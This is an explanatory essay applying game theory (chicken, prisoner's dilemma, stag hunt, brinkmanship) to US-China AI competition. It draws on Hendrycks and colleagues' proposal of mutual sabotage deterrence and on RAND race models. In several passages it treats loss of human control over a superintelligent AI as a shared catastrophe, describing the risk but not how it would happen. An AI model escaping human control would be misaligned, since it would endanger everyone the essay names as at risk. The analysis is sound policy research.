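# Chicken, brinkmanship and mutual sabotage deterrence as models of great-power AI rivalry

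## What chicken, deterrence and an AI race are

Chicken is a game in which each of two players wants the other to give way, and both dread what happens if neither does. In the usual version, two drivers speed straight towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other holds course is the "chicken" and loses face. If both swerve, they come out about even, and if neither does, they crash. Political writers began using the game in the late 1950s to describe nuclear crises, and some strategists now apply it to the United States and China, whose companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and the founder of the data company Scale AI, Wang. It describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", a condition in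 which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

### The game and its payoffs

Two drivers with two options each can produce four outcomes. Each cell below gives driver A's payoff first and driver B's second.

| | B swerves | B holds course |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (2, 4) |
| **A holds course** | T, S (4, 2) | P, P (0, 0) |

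The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs of a car crash or an AI race. For most purposes, only their order matters.

The payoff letters from the driving game also apply to an AI race if swerving stands for restraint and holding course stands for racing. T ("temptation") is the payoff for racing alone, and R ("reward") is the payoff for mutual restraint. S ("sucker's payoff") goes to a player who shows restraint while the other races, and P ("punishment") goes to both when both race. In chicken, the order from best to worst is T, R, S, P, with S above P because crashing is worse than losing face.

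The prisoner's dilemma reverses the order of the last two payoffs, giving T, R, P, S, so with the same four numbers P is worth 2 and S is worth 0. The name comes from a story in which the police separately offer two suspects a lighter sentence for informing on each other. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by informing (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both inform and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping quiet. In chicken, neither driver has a choice that is always best, because each does better by holding course if the other swerves and by swerving if the other holds course.

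Game theorists predict behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only his or her own. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both prisoners inform. Chicken has two in which the drivers make definite choices, and in each of them one driver holds course while the other swerves. If A holds course and B swerves, A gets 4 and would drop to 3 by swerving too, while B gets 2 and would drop to 0 by holding course. The same is true with the roles reversed. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise 3 to 4 by holding course. The theory gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other, but each driver strongly prefers the one in which the other swerves, and most of the manoeuvring in chicken is an attempt to bring that outcome about.

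In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, and with these payoffs each swerves two times in three. Against such an opponent, swerving yields 3 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, while holding course yields 4 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. Both choices average about 2.7, so neither driver can gain by changing the odds. They crash one time in nine, and on average each gets less than the 3 they would get by agreeing to swerve.

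### Where the image came from

The philosopher Bertrand Russell applied the game of chicken to nuclear politics in his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*. He described young men racing towards each other along a white line down the middle of a road, and likened them to statesmen who practised brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to put pressure on a rival. He objected on moral grounds that the young men risk mainly their own lives, whereas the statesmen risk the lives of hundreds of millions of people who never agreed to play. He also expected brinkmanship to end in disaster eventually, when neither side could bear to lose face.

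In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling treated chicken as a situation that states can find themselves in whether they like it or not, and observed that anyone who publicly declines a challenge to play has already played. In the same year, the psychologists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published "The Game of Chicken", which set out the payoffs in a table and reported what happened when students played the game repeatedly in a laboratory. The payoff labels T, R, S and P come from their earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma.

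### Deterrence and its relatives

A state in a game of chicken can try to change its rival's behavior through deterrence or compellence. Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to harm the rival if it goes ahead. NATO members, for instance, promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all so that the Soviet Union would not invade Western Europe. Compellence, Schelling's term, means using threats to make a rival do or undo something, as when President Kennedy demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already shipped to Cuba. Compellence is usually harder, because a state can comply with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, which lets it give way without being noticed. Threatening to wreck an AI project if a rival starts it is deterrence, while threatening to wreck one already under way unless the rival shuts it down is compellence.

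Deterrence comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate after the act, and the standard example is a nuclear strike on the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. Taiwan hopes to do this by buying mines and anti-ship missiles that could stop a landing force at sea.

If threats fail, or if a state does not trust them, it may attack first. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Russell, a near-pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to halt its rise. A preemptive attack aims to forestall an assault that the attacker thinks is imminent. In June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Israel's leaders said they attacked because Egypt was about to strike, though historians still argue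 over how imminent the danger was.

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is two-way deterrence by punishment. Each side can still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear first strike, so neither has a reason to launch one. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept missile submarines hidden at sea partly to preserve their ability to retaliate. The phrase "mutual assured AI malfunction" is modeled on MAD, with sabotage of AI projects in place of the destruction of cities.

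### The AI race at the end of 2026

The "AI race" is a loose name for a competition over AI models, the chips and datacentres that run them, and the people who know how to build them. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

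The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government tester, reached a similar figure in April 2026, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, but was still behind the leading American models. The gap may be growing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months and cited American export controls on chips among the causes.

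Other measures make the contest look much closer. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported in April that 2.7% separated the top American and Chinese models, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure need not conflict with the American ones, because a percentage compares scores on a given day, while a lag in months measures how long one side takes to reach a score the other has already achieved. A leading model of December 2025 scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index. In early 2026, the best open-weight models scored only eight points below the best closed ones on that index, a gap Epoch AI estimated to be four months.

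The two countries' AI industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers.

How much of China's AI progress is its own is disputed, mainly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do this with their own models, but the dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. In April 2026 the White House accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) traced the accusation to American companies' suspicions about thousands of fake user accounts.

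If the accusation is right, the size of the gap depends partly on American behaviour. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example by distilling American models and smuggling chips. They argue that the question should be how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

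Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. During the visit, Donald Trump called AI a big topic but added "I want to leave it exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Associated Press saw no major breakthroughs. Such a channel may help stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country may build.

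In November an interviewer for CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. "I don't mind guardrails," he replied, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), but he did not want regulations to leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. (China has in fact required providers of public chatbots to pass security reviews since 2023.) In the table's notation, the deep second position is S, the payoff for restraint while the other side races. Trump clearly dislikes S, but he did not say whether he thinks it better or worse than P, a race in which both sides run the full risk. That ranking distinguishes chicken from the prisoner's dilemma.

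Ten days later the two leaders met again, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026), while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Within a day, analysts told CNA that new American curbs on AI chips would test the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

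### Superintelligence and why a lead might be decisive

A gap of seven or eight months would matter little in most industries, but strategists worry about it in AI because the race may lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define this as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of 2026, the White House uses "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI of any kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House account of the September agreement, which refers to "SI incidents" where the Chinese text has "AI incidents". Here superintelligence always has the narrower meaning.

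One possible route to it is an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AI systems designs the next. This could turn a short lead into a long one. If, for illustration, automated research ran at ten times the pace of human research, a country that automated seven months early could do almost six years' worth of research at the human pace before its rival began automating.

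Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up every later military invention, so its sole owner might gain several decisive weapons in quick succession. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its adversaries in most respects, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once, but those adversaries would keep a working nuclear deterrent. If a state had a "strategic monopoly", its adversaries would lose that deterrent too. AI that could track submarines, locate mobile missile launchers or make missile defence reliable would remove the ability to strike back, which mutual assured destruction depends on.

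Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins," according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). A government that believes this has a reason to race if it is ahead. If it is behind, it has a more dangerous reason to act, because a rival's lead that looks temporary today may look permanent in a year, and any sabotage or attack on a datacentre would have to come before then.

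## When an AI race is chicken and when it is a prisoner's dilemma

Even if a government believes the winner of the AI race takes everything, its best response to a rival that is already racing depends on which game they are in. It should race too in a prisoner's dilemma but hold back in chicken. Advocates of racing usually assume the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct and dispute their case in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most or all mental tasks.) Much of the dispute is about how much a second racer adds to the danger that one racer already creates.

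### When one racer brings all the risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, presents a simple model of the race. Two states simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risk. Restraint in this model means going more slowly and carefully, not stopping.

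The state that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared risks, including loss of control, new weapons and war.

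To compare the expected payoffs, let g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) be what a state gains on average by accelerating alone, before counting the risk.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | The same, using g |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | (A + B)/2 | R |
| Race alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | R + g − c |
| Hold back alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | R − g − c |
| Both race (P) | (A + B)/2 − c | R − c |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when T exceeds R, which happens when g is greater than c. If the rival races, the state must choose between P and S. Both include c, so it cancels out and racing is better by g. A state that expects its rival to race should therefore race too, however terrible the risk, because holding back would not reduce it.

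The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when g exceeds c. When c exceeds g, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. Others call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others do, but will chase a hare if he expects them to leave. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint.

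Chicken cannot arise here, because it requires yielding to be the best reply to a racing rival. In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues say that chicken would require the slower state to be more likely to win, and either the prize for second place to exceed the prize for first or the cost of acceleration to be negative. These conditions are not strict enough. S exceeds P only if g is negative, and T then exceeds R only if c is even lower, so acceleration would always have to benefit both states. Abraham and colleagues rightly call this implausible.

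*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a stronger form of the cancellation in a model where firms or states can delay deploying AGI and faster deployment brings more risk. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so its size does not affect the decision to wait or deploy. A larger catastrophe widens what the paper calls the suicide region, the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. The RAND model is less bleak because two states avoid c if both hold back. If c is large enough, holding back is a stable outcome, provided the states can trust each other to do it.

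Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, with a fixed chance in each round that someone reaches AGI and ends the game. Until then, both states collect smaller returns from ordinary AI. Suppose that g is 20 and c is 10, so that racing alone offers an extra 10 when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns each state at least 1.1 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far off, but it still has to earn more than racing alone in the meantime, which is doubtful when better models attract customers.

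The condition can be relaxed if both states hold back under a threat that, once either cheats, both will race permanently. If AGI is remote enough, mutual restraint then only needs a higher payoff than mutual racing. The threat depends on each state being able to detect cheating, and it no longer works once either has AGI.

### The case for a stag hunt

Several other writers have concluded that the race is, or could become, a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, has the simplest model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. A side that builds it and keeps control gets W, and its rival loses the same amount. The winner loses control with probability p, in which case both sides get D, a very large negative number representing doom.

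A lone builder can expect (1 − p)W − p|D|, where |D| is the size of the loss from doom. This is better than 0 only if p is below W/(W + |D|), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is at 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of losing cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although it raises the trust each side needs before it will hold back.

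The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, and infers that, by the companies' own estimates, an agreement with China should be possible. But governments would have to sign any such agreement, and nobody knows how they weigh victory against doom. One reader replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to value W very highly, which would push the crossover back up.

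In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that this same assumption is a reason not to race, because a state that pursued superintelligence would invite attack, risk losing control of something stronger than any army, and give a few of its own citizens enough power to end democracy at home. Their illustrative payoffs, interpreted to fit their text, are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone.

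With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could support a treaty. They also give an example in which this logic fails. A state will build superintelligence if it sees a 10% risk of losing control by building it and a 20% risk that its rival will build it otherwise. A treaty would have to bring the risk of the rival building it below 10%.

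*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that need not be equals. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none but makes winning less likely. The outcome depends on the leader's lead, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty of the technology and the harm from losing control. According to the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty should always race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each state should pause whatever the other does.

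When one side has a large lead, Roussel and colleagues find a region, which they call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. One side yields, as in chicken, but not out of fear. The leader is likely to win even at the safer pace, while the laggard has a small chance of winning that it can improve only by cutting corners. If the United States really is seven or eight months ahead, this unequal game may describe the rivalry better than any game between equals.

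These works are not wholly independent, since Dung also co-wrote the paper with Roussel. In each of them, as in the RAND model, one dangerous project is enough to cause the shared disaster, and a second adds little or nothing to it.

### What chicken requires

Abraham and colleagues list that feature among the assumptions that later work could change. They note that the game may change if two racers are more dangerous than one. The derivation below assumes that two racers are more dangerous, and uses illustrative numbers.

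Let c1 be the shared cost if one state races and c2 the cost if both do. The payoffs become T = R + g − c1, S = R − g − c1 and P = R − c2. As before, racing is the best reply to restraint if g exceeds c1. Holding back is now the better reply to a racing rival if R − g − c1 is greater than R − c2, which means that c2 − c1, the extra cost of joining in, must exceed g. The game is chicken only if both conditions hold, so the prize must outweigh the danger that one racer creates but not the further danger that a second one adds.

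Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.25. Then R is 60 and g is 0.25 × 80, or 20. Changing only the two costs can produce every game.

| Game | Condition | c1, c2 | T | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | g > c1 and c2 − c1 > g | 10, 60 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | g > c1 and c2 − c1 < g | 10, 25 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| Stag hunt | g < c1 and c2 − c1 < g | 30, 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
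| Harmony | g < c1 and c2 − c1 > g | 30, 60 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

In harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does, so there is no conflict to resolve. Mutual restraint is harder to reach in the table's stag hunt than in Katzke and Futerman's. In the table's version, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same, compared with about 11% in theirs. So two people can agree that the race is a stag hunt and still disagree about whether a treaty is likely to work.

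The chicken payoffs fall in the same order as the drivers' 4, 3, 2 and 0, so there are again two equilibria in which one state races and the other holds back, as well as a mixed equilibrium. If the rival races with probability q, a state's expected payoff is 70(1 − q) from racing and 60(1 − q) + 30q from holding back. The two are equal when q is 0.25. In the mixed equilibrium, each state therefore races a quarter of the time, both race 6.25% of the time, and each averages 52.5, compared with the 60 each would get from mutual restraint.

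Governments do not choose policy at random, and people in laboratory games often depart from these odds, but q can also describe how unsure each side is about what the other will do. In general, q equals (g − c1)/(c2 − 2c1). If the cost of both states racing rises from 60 to 120, each state races only 10% of the time and both race 1% of the time. In chicken, a worse disaster does deter racing, because a state can still prevent the worst of it by yielding.

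### What could make a second racer so dangerous

The two conditions for chicken imply that c2 must be more than twice c1. Independent accidents cannot produce that. Suppose each racer has a separate 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs 100. One racer brings an expected cost of 10. Two bring 19 rather than 20, because the disaster costs 100 even if both cause it. The second racer always adds less than the first, whatever the probability. The LessWrong author reaches the compatible conclusion that if the loser's AI can also cause doom, the game can also be harmony, but still not chicken.

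Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, removes even the extra 9. Each developer in the model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest restrictions anyone has chosen pass an unknown threshold. The most reckless developer therefore sets the risk for everyone, and a second, equally reckless developer adds no further risk.

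Competition still does great harm in the model because it makes everyone more reckless. A lone developer could win while staying within limits it knew to be safe, but two competing developers cannot. In Polborn's numerical example, where the benefit of victory is only a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, two developers face a risk of catastrophe of about 7% if looser restrictions give a moderate advantage and about 42% if they give an overwhelming one. The risk is highest with two developers. With three, it falls slightly, to 6% and 39%, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide a three-way contest.

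This suggests a plausible reason a race could be chicken. A state with no close rival can spend months on testing, while two states running level may feel they have no time for any. Abraham and colleagues treat acceleration as equally reckless in either case. If it is much more reckless when both states accelerate, c2 could be several times c1.

War between the racers is another candidate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare, perhaps including decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and to leave less time to think in a crisis. They also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states could therefore misjudge the balance of power and go to war, each believing it would probably win. These dangers come from rivalry, so they belong mostly in c2.

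But a lone racer can also provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state pursuing superintelligence runs a serious risk of attack unless its rivals do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. By that reasoning, a rival that has joined the race and thinks it can win may be less likely to attack than one that has not joined. The harm from war would then fall heavily on c1, and the game would move away from chicken and towards a stag hunt.

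The effect of sabotage depends on who carries it out. If only racers sabotage, a lone racer faces no sabotage from a restrained rival, while two racers sabotage each other's projects and also risk retaliation. This tends to make c1 low and c2 high. In the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, a state would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance, even if it was not racing itself. If that threat worked, racing alone would become worse than mutual restraint, so T would fall below R and racing would no longer be a game of chicken. The contest of nerves would come later, when a threatened state has to choose whether to stop and its rival has to choose whether to carry out the threat.

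*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each state does better by sabotaging the other, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. In chicken, mutual sabotage would be the crash that both sides try to avoid. Which game applies depends on whether a state that is already being sabotaged gains or loses by hitting back. If each attack does modest damage and leads to nothing worse, hitting back is sensible and the two states may carry on indefinitely, but if retaliation could lead to war, one of them should want to stop.

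Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes competition worse. Abraham and colleagues are more optimistic about repeated play. Root finds that the two states might cooperate under some conditions, but only when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems.

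### Why the right policy in one game is wrong in another

The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in a 1971 article, "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics". He associated the prisoner's dilemma with arms races and chicken with crises. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side arms partly because it fears that the other will exploit its restraint. A threat to answer arms with arms is easy to believe, since carrying it out is better than being exploited. In chicken, each side is trying to coerce the other, and a threat to match the other's defiance is suspect because a state would rather back down than carry it out. The outcome depends on each side's critical risk, which is the highest chance of disaster it will accept before it prefers to yield.

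Firmness that is prudent in one game can therefore be disastrous in another. Suppose Washington publicly and irrevocably commits to racing, whatever Beijing does. With the payoffs in the table, Beijing yields in chicken, and the United States gets 70. In the prisoner's dilemma, Beijing races too and both get 35. In the stag hunt, both get 20 instead of the 60 each would have got from an agreement. An equally firm promise of restraint would give the United States 60 in the stag hunt but only 30 in the other two games.

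A government may not know which game it is in. Suppose Washington is sure China will race but cannot tell whether the damage from a double race would be 25, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, or 60, which makes it chicken. If Washington races, it gets 35 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in chicken. If it holds back, it gets 30 in both. It should race only if it is more than about 86% confident that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. That threshold depends on the assumed payoffs, but it shows that one mistake can be much worse than the other. Here Washington loses 30 if it races in chicken, compared with 5 if it holds back in a prisoner's dilemma.

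The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Beijing puts the damage from a double race at 25 and Washington puts it at 60, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will yield if it knows this. The less worried state gets 70 and the other gets 30, so each has a reason to sound unworried. Growing alarm about AI may also fail to bring the restraint some people hope for, because if only one side is alarmed, its alarm may just determine who yields.

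Different parts of the relationship can also be different games. According to James Fearon, political scientists known as cooperation theorists held that issues between states differ in strategic structure, and that this structure largely determines what obstacle the states must overcome. Fearon himself argued that states usually have to haggle over the terms of an agreement first and then stop each other from cheating on it. Even if the AI race is a stag hunt, the haggling could resemble chicken, because both governments might prefer a joint slowdown to a race while each holds out for terms that slow the other more.

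This analysis assumes that both states are considering a race. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, the United States is now deciding whether racing alone is worth the risk, which depends on g and c1. The danger of a double race would matter once American racing persuaded China to race too.

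## Brinkmanship as a contest in taking shared risk

Snyder observed that a threat to match a rival's defiance is suspect in chicken. If Washington vows to race no matter what Beijing does, and Beijing races anyway, Washington gets 0 for keeping its word and 30 for breaking it under the chicken payoffs used above.

Daniel Ellsberg analysed threats in a 1959 lecture, which RAND reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his game, the victim of a threat resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts that choice or punishes it. Punishment usually hurts the threatener too, so threats have what the lecture's abstract calls a "built-in implausibility".

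Nuclear weapons made the problem acute because, under mutual assured destruction, either superpower could inflict more damage in a war than any prize was worth, but neither could plausibly threaten to start one. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003), the political scientist Robert Powell asks why the two arsenals did not cancel each other out.

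### The threat that leaves something to chance

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, that a state that would never choose disaster may still be willing to run some risk of it. It can therefore threaten to start something that neither side fully controls, such as a crisis or a limited war. In Schelling's example, if one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat will not be believed, but rocking the boat is more persuasive.

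Schelling also imagined two people roped together at the brink of a cliff. The brink is a slope that gets steeper towards the drop, and nobody knows exactly how slippery it is. Someone who edges down it may fall despite trying not to, and will drag the other down too. If the edge were sharp, either could stand beside it safely, and a threat to jump would be as hard to believe as any other threat of suicide.

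Brinkmanship works only if the danger grows gradually. Schelling described a driver who floors the accelerator and demands that an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. The driver starts carrying out the threat as he makes it, since the car might crash before the hitchhiker can comply. If the car were perfectly safe below a speed of sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have nothing to threaten with. The risk must also be small enough to bear for as long as the rival needs to respond. A 1% weekly risk of disaster, one of Schelling's figures, adds up to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

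In a nuclear crisis, chance could enter through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a government that misreads its rival. Schelling pointed out that a state may make a threat that depends on chance without realising it, as a by-product of precautions it takes for other reasons.

### How much risk a player will accept

Shared risk forces a player to yield only if it exceeds that player's critical risk, an idea that goes back to Ellsberg's lecture. Let q be the chance that the rival will stand firm. A player who also stands firm gets P with probability q and T otherwise, while a player who yields gets S for certain. Standing firm is better as long as

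(1 − q)T + qP > S, which means q < (T − S)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is how much worse yielding is than winning, and the bottom is how much worse disaster is than winning. With T = 70, S = 30 and P = 0, the critical risk is 40/70, or 57%. This is higher than the 25% at which a state was indifferent in the previous section's simultaneous game, where a state that held back could hope that its rival would do the same and that both would get 60. Here the rival has already made its demand, so yielding brings only 30.

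| Change | T | S | P | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payoffs | 70 | 30 | 0 | 57% |
| Winning is worth more | 90 | 30 | 0 | 67% |
| Yielding is more painful | 70 | 10 | 0 | 86% |
| Yielding is less painful | 70 | 50 | 0 | 29% |
| Disaster is worse | 70 | 30 | −70 | 29% |
| Disaster is much worse | 70 | 30 | −330 | 10% |

Offering a rival better terms for yielding can therefore weaken its resistance as much as making the disaster worse would. In the table, raising S by 20 has the same effect as lowering P by 70, and it endangers nobody.

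### Powell's models of a crisis

The formula gives the maximum risk that one player would accept, but the outcome of a crisis also depends on what each side believes about the other. Powell's *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987) and *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) model a crisis as a series of turns in which a state can back down or escalate, and each escalation adds to the chance of disaster. In the 1988 model, neither state knows the other's resolve.

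In Powell's simpler 2003 version, the chance that the crisis has gone out of control rises with time, and each state decides how high to let it rise before quitting. A state's resolve is the largest risk it would run if it could be sure of winning by doing so. Powell's formula for resolve is the same as the one for critical risk, with different notation, but the risk is now that events get out of hand before the rival gives up.

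Suppose one state would let the risk reach 5% and the other 8%. The first quits at 5% and the second wins, but both have run a 5% risk. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins and everyone, including the losers, pays the second-highest bid. Nobody would bid if they knew they would lose. So if both states know which is more resolute, the less resolute one gives way at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one.

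Even then, states stop well short of their limits. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept a 10% risk in exchange for certain victory, but holding out a little longer only slightly improves its chance of winning.

A state accepts more risk if it is more resolute and less if it thinks its rival is tough. The more resolute side therefore tends to prevail, but it can lose if it overestimates its rival's resolve. In the 1987 model, the state with the weakest resolve sometimes wins, and in Powell's 1988 model, correcting misperceptions can make a crisis less stable.

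*Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (Kenkel and Schram, 2024) proves that in any "contest of nerves", however the states bargain or bluff, a state with more private resolve takes greater risks and does better on average. The less resolved state can still win, because the result compares how one state would fare with more or less resolve and does not predict which of two states will win.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The 2003 model assumes that states cannot change how fast the danger grows, that payoffs stay the same throughout the crisis, and that each government acts as a single calculating player. Military strength has almost no role in standard accounts of brinkmanship, which Powell came to see as a problem. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off that leaders have faced in some crises, where using more force improves the chance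 of winning but also raises the risk of disaster. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival with a threat that relies much less on chance. The state threatens a limited conventional success, provided it can achieve this without escalating further than it wants.

The models imply that measures meant to make a contest safer may not reduce the overall risk. According to Powell, the economist Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that states run the same total risk however quickly the danger grows, because they quit sooner when it grows fast and later when it grows slowly. Powell finds that missile defences can even raise the chance of a nuclear strike on the United States, because they make disaster less damaging to the country, which then pushes harder. Only extremely good defences would outweigh this effect.

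If an AI race worked the same way, safety techniques that made each month of racing less dangerous might lead both governments to race for longer. That would require them to know the risk and to treat it as their main reason for stopping, and neither is obviously true.

### The disaster an AI race could bring

The shared disaster in an AI race could be a war or the loss of meaningful human control over an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if anyone launches a full-speed intelligence recursion, and they think one state's failure would endanger all the others.

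*Superintelligence Strategy* nevertheless predicts that governments will be tempted to take the risk. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who feel the same way about a rival's superintelligence might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, and if several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette". One pull of the trigger on a six-chamber revolver carries a risk of about 17%, close to the 19% combined risk from two racers who each run an independent 10% risk.

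Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with a standard from the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton told Robert Oppenheimer that a risk above three in a million would be too high. Under the critical-risk formula, someone who will accept a 10% risk treats disaster as ten times as far below victory as yielding is. Compton's limit implies a ratio of about 333,000.

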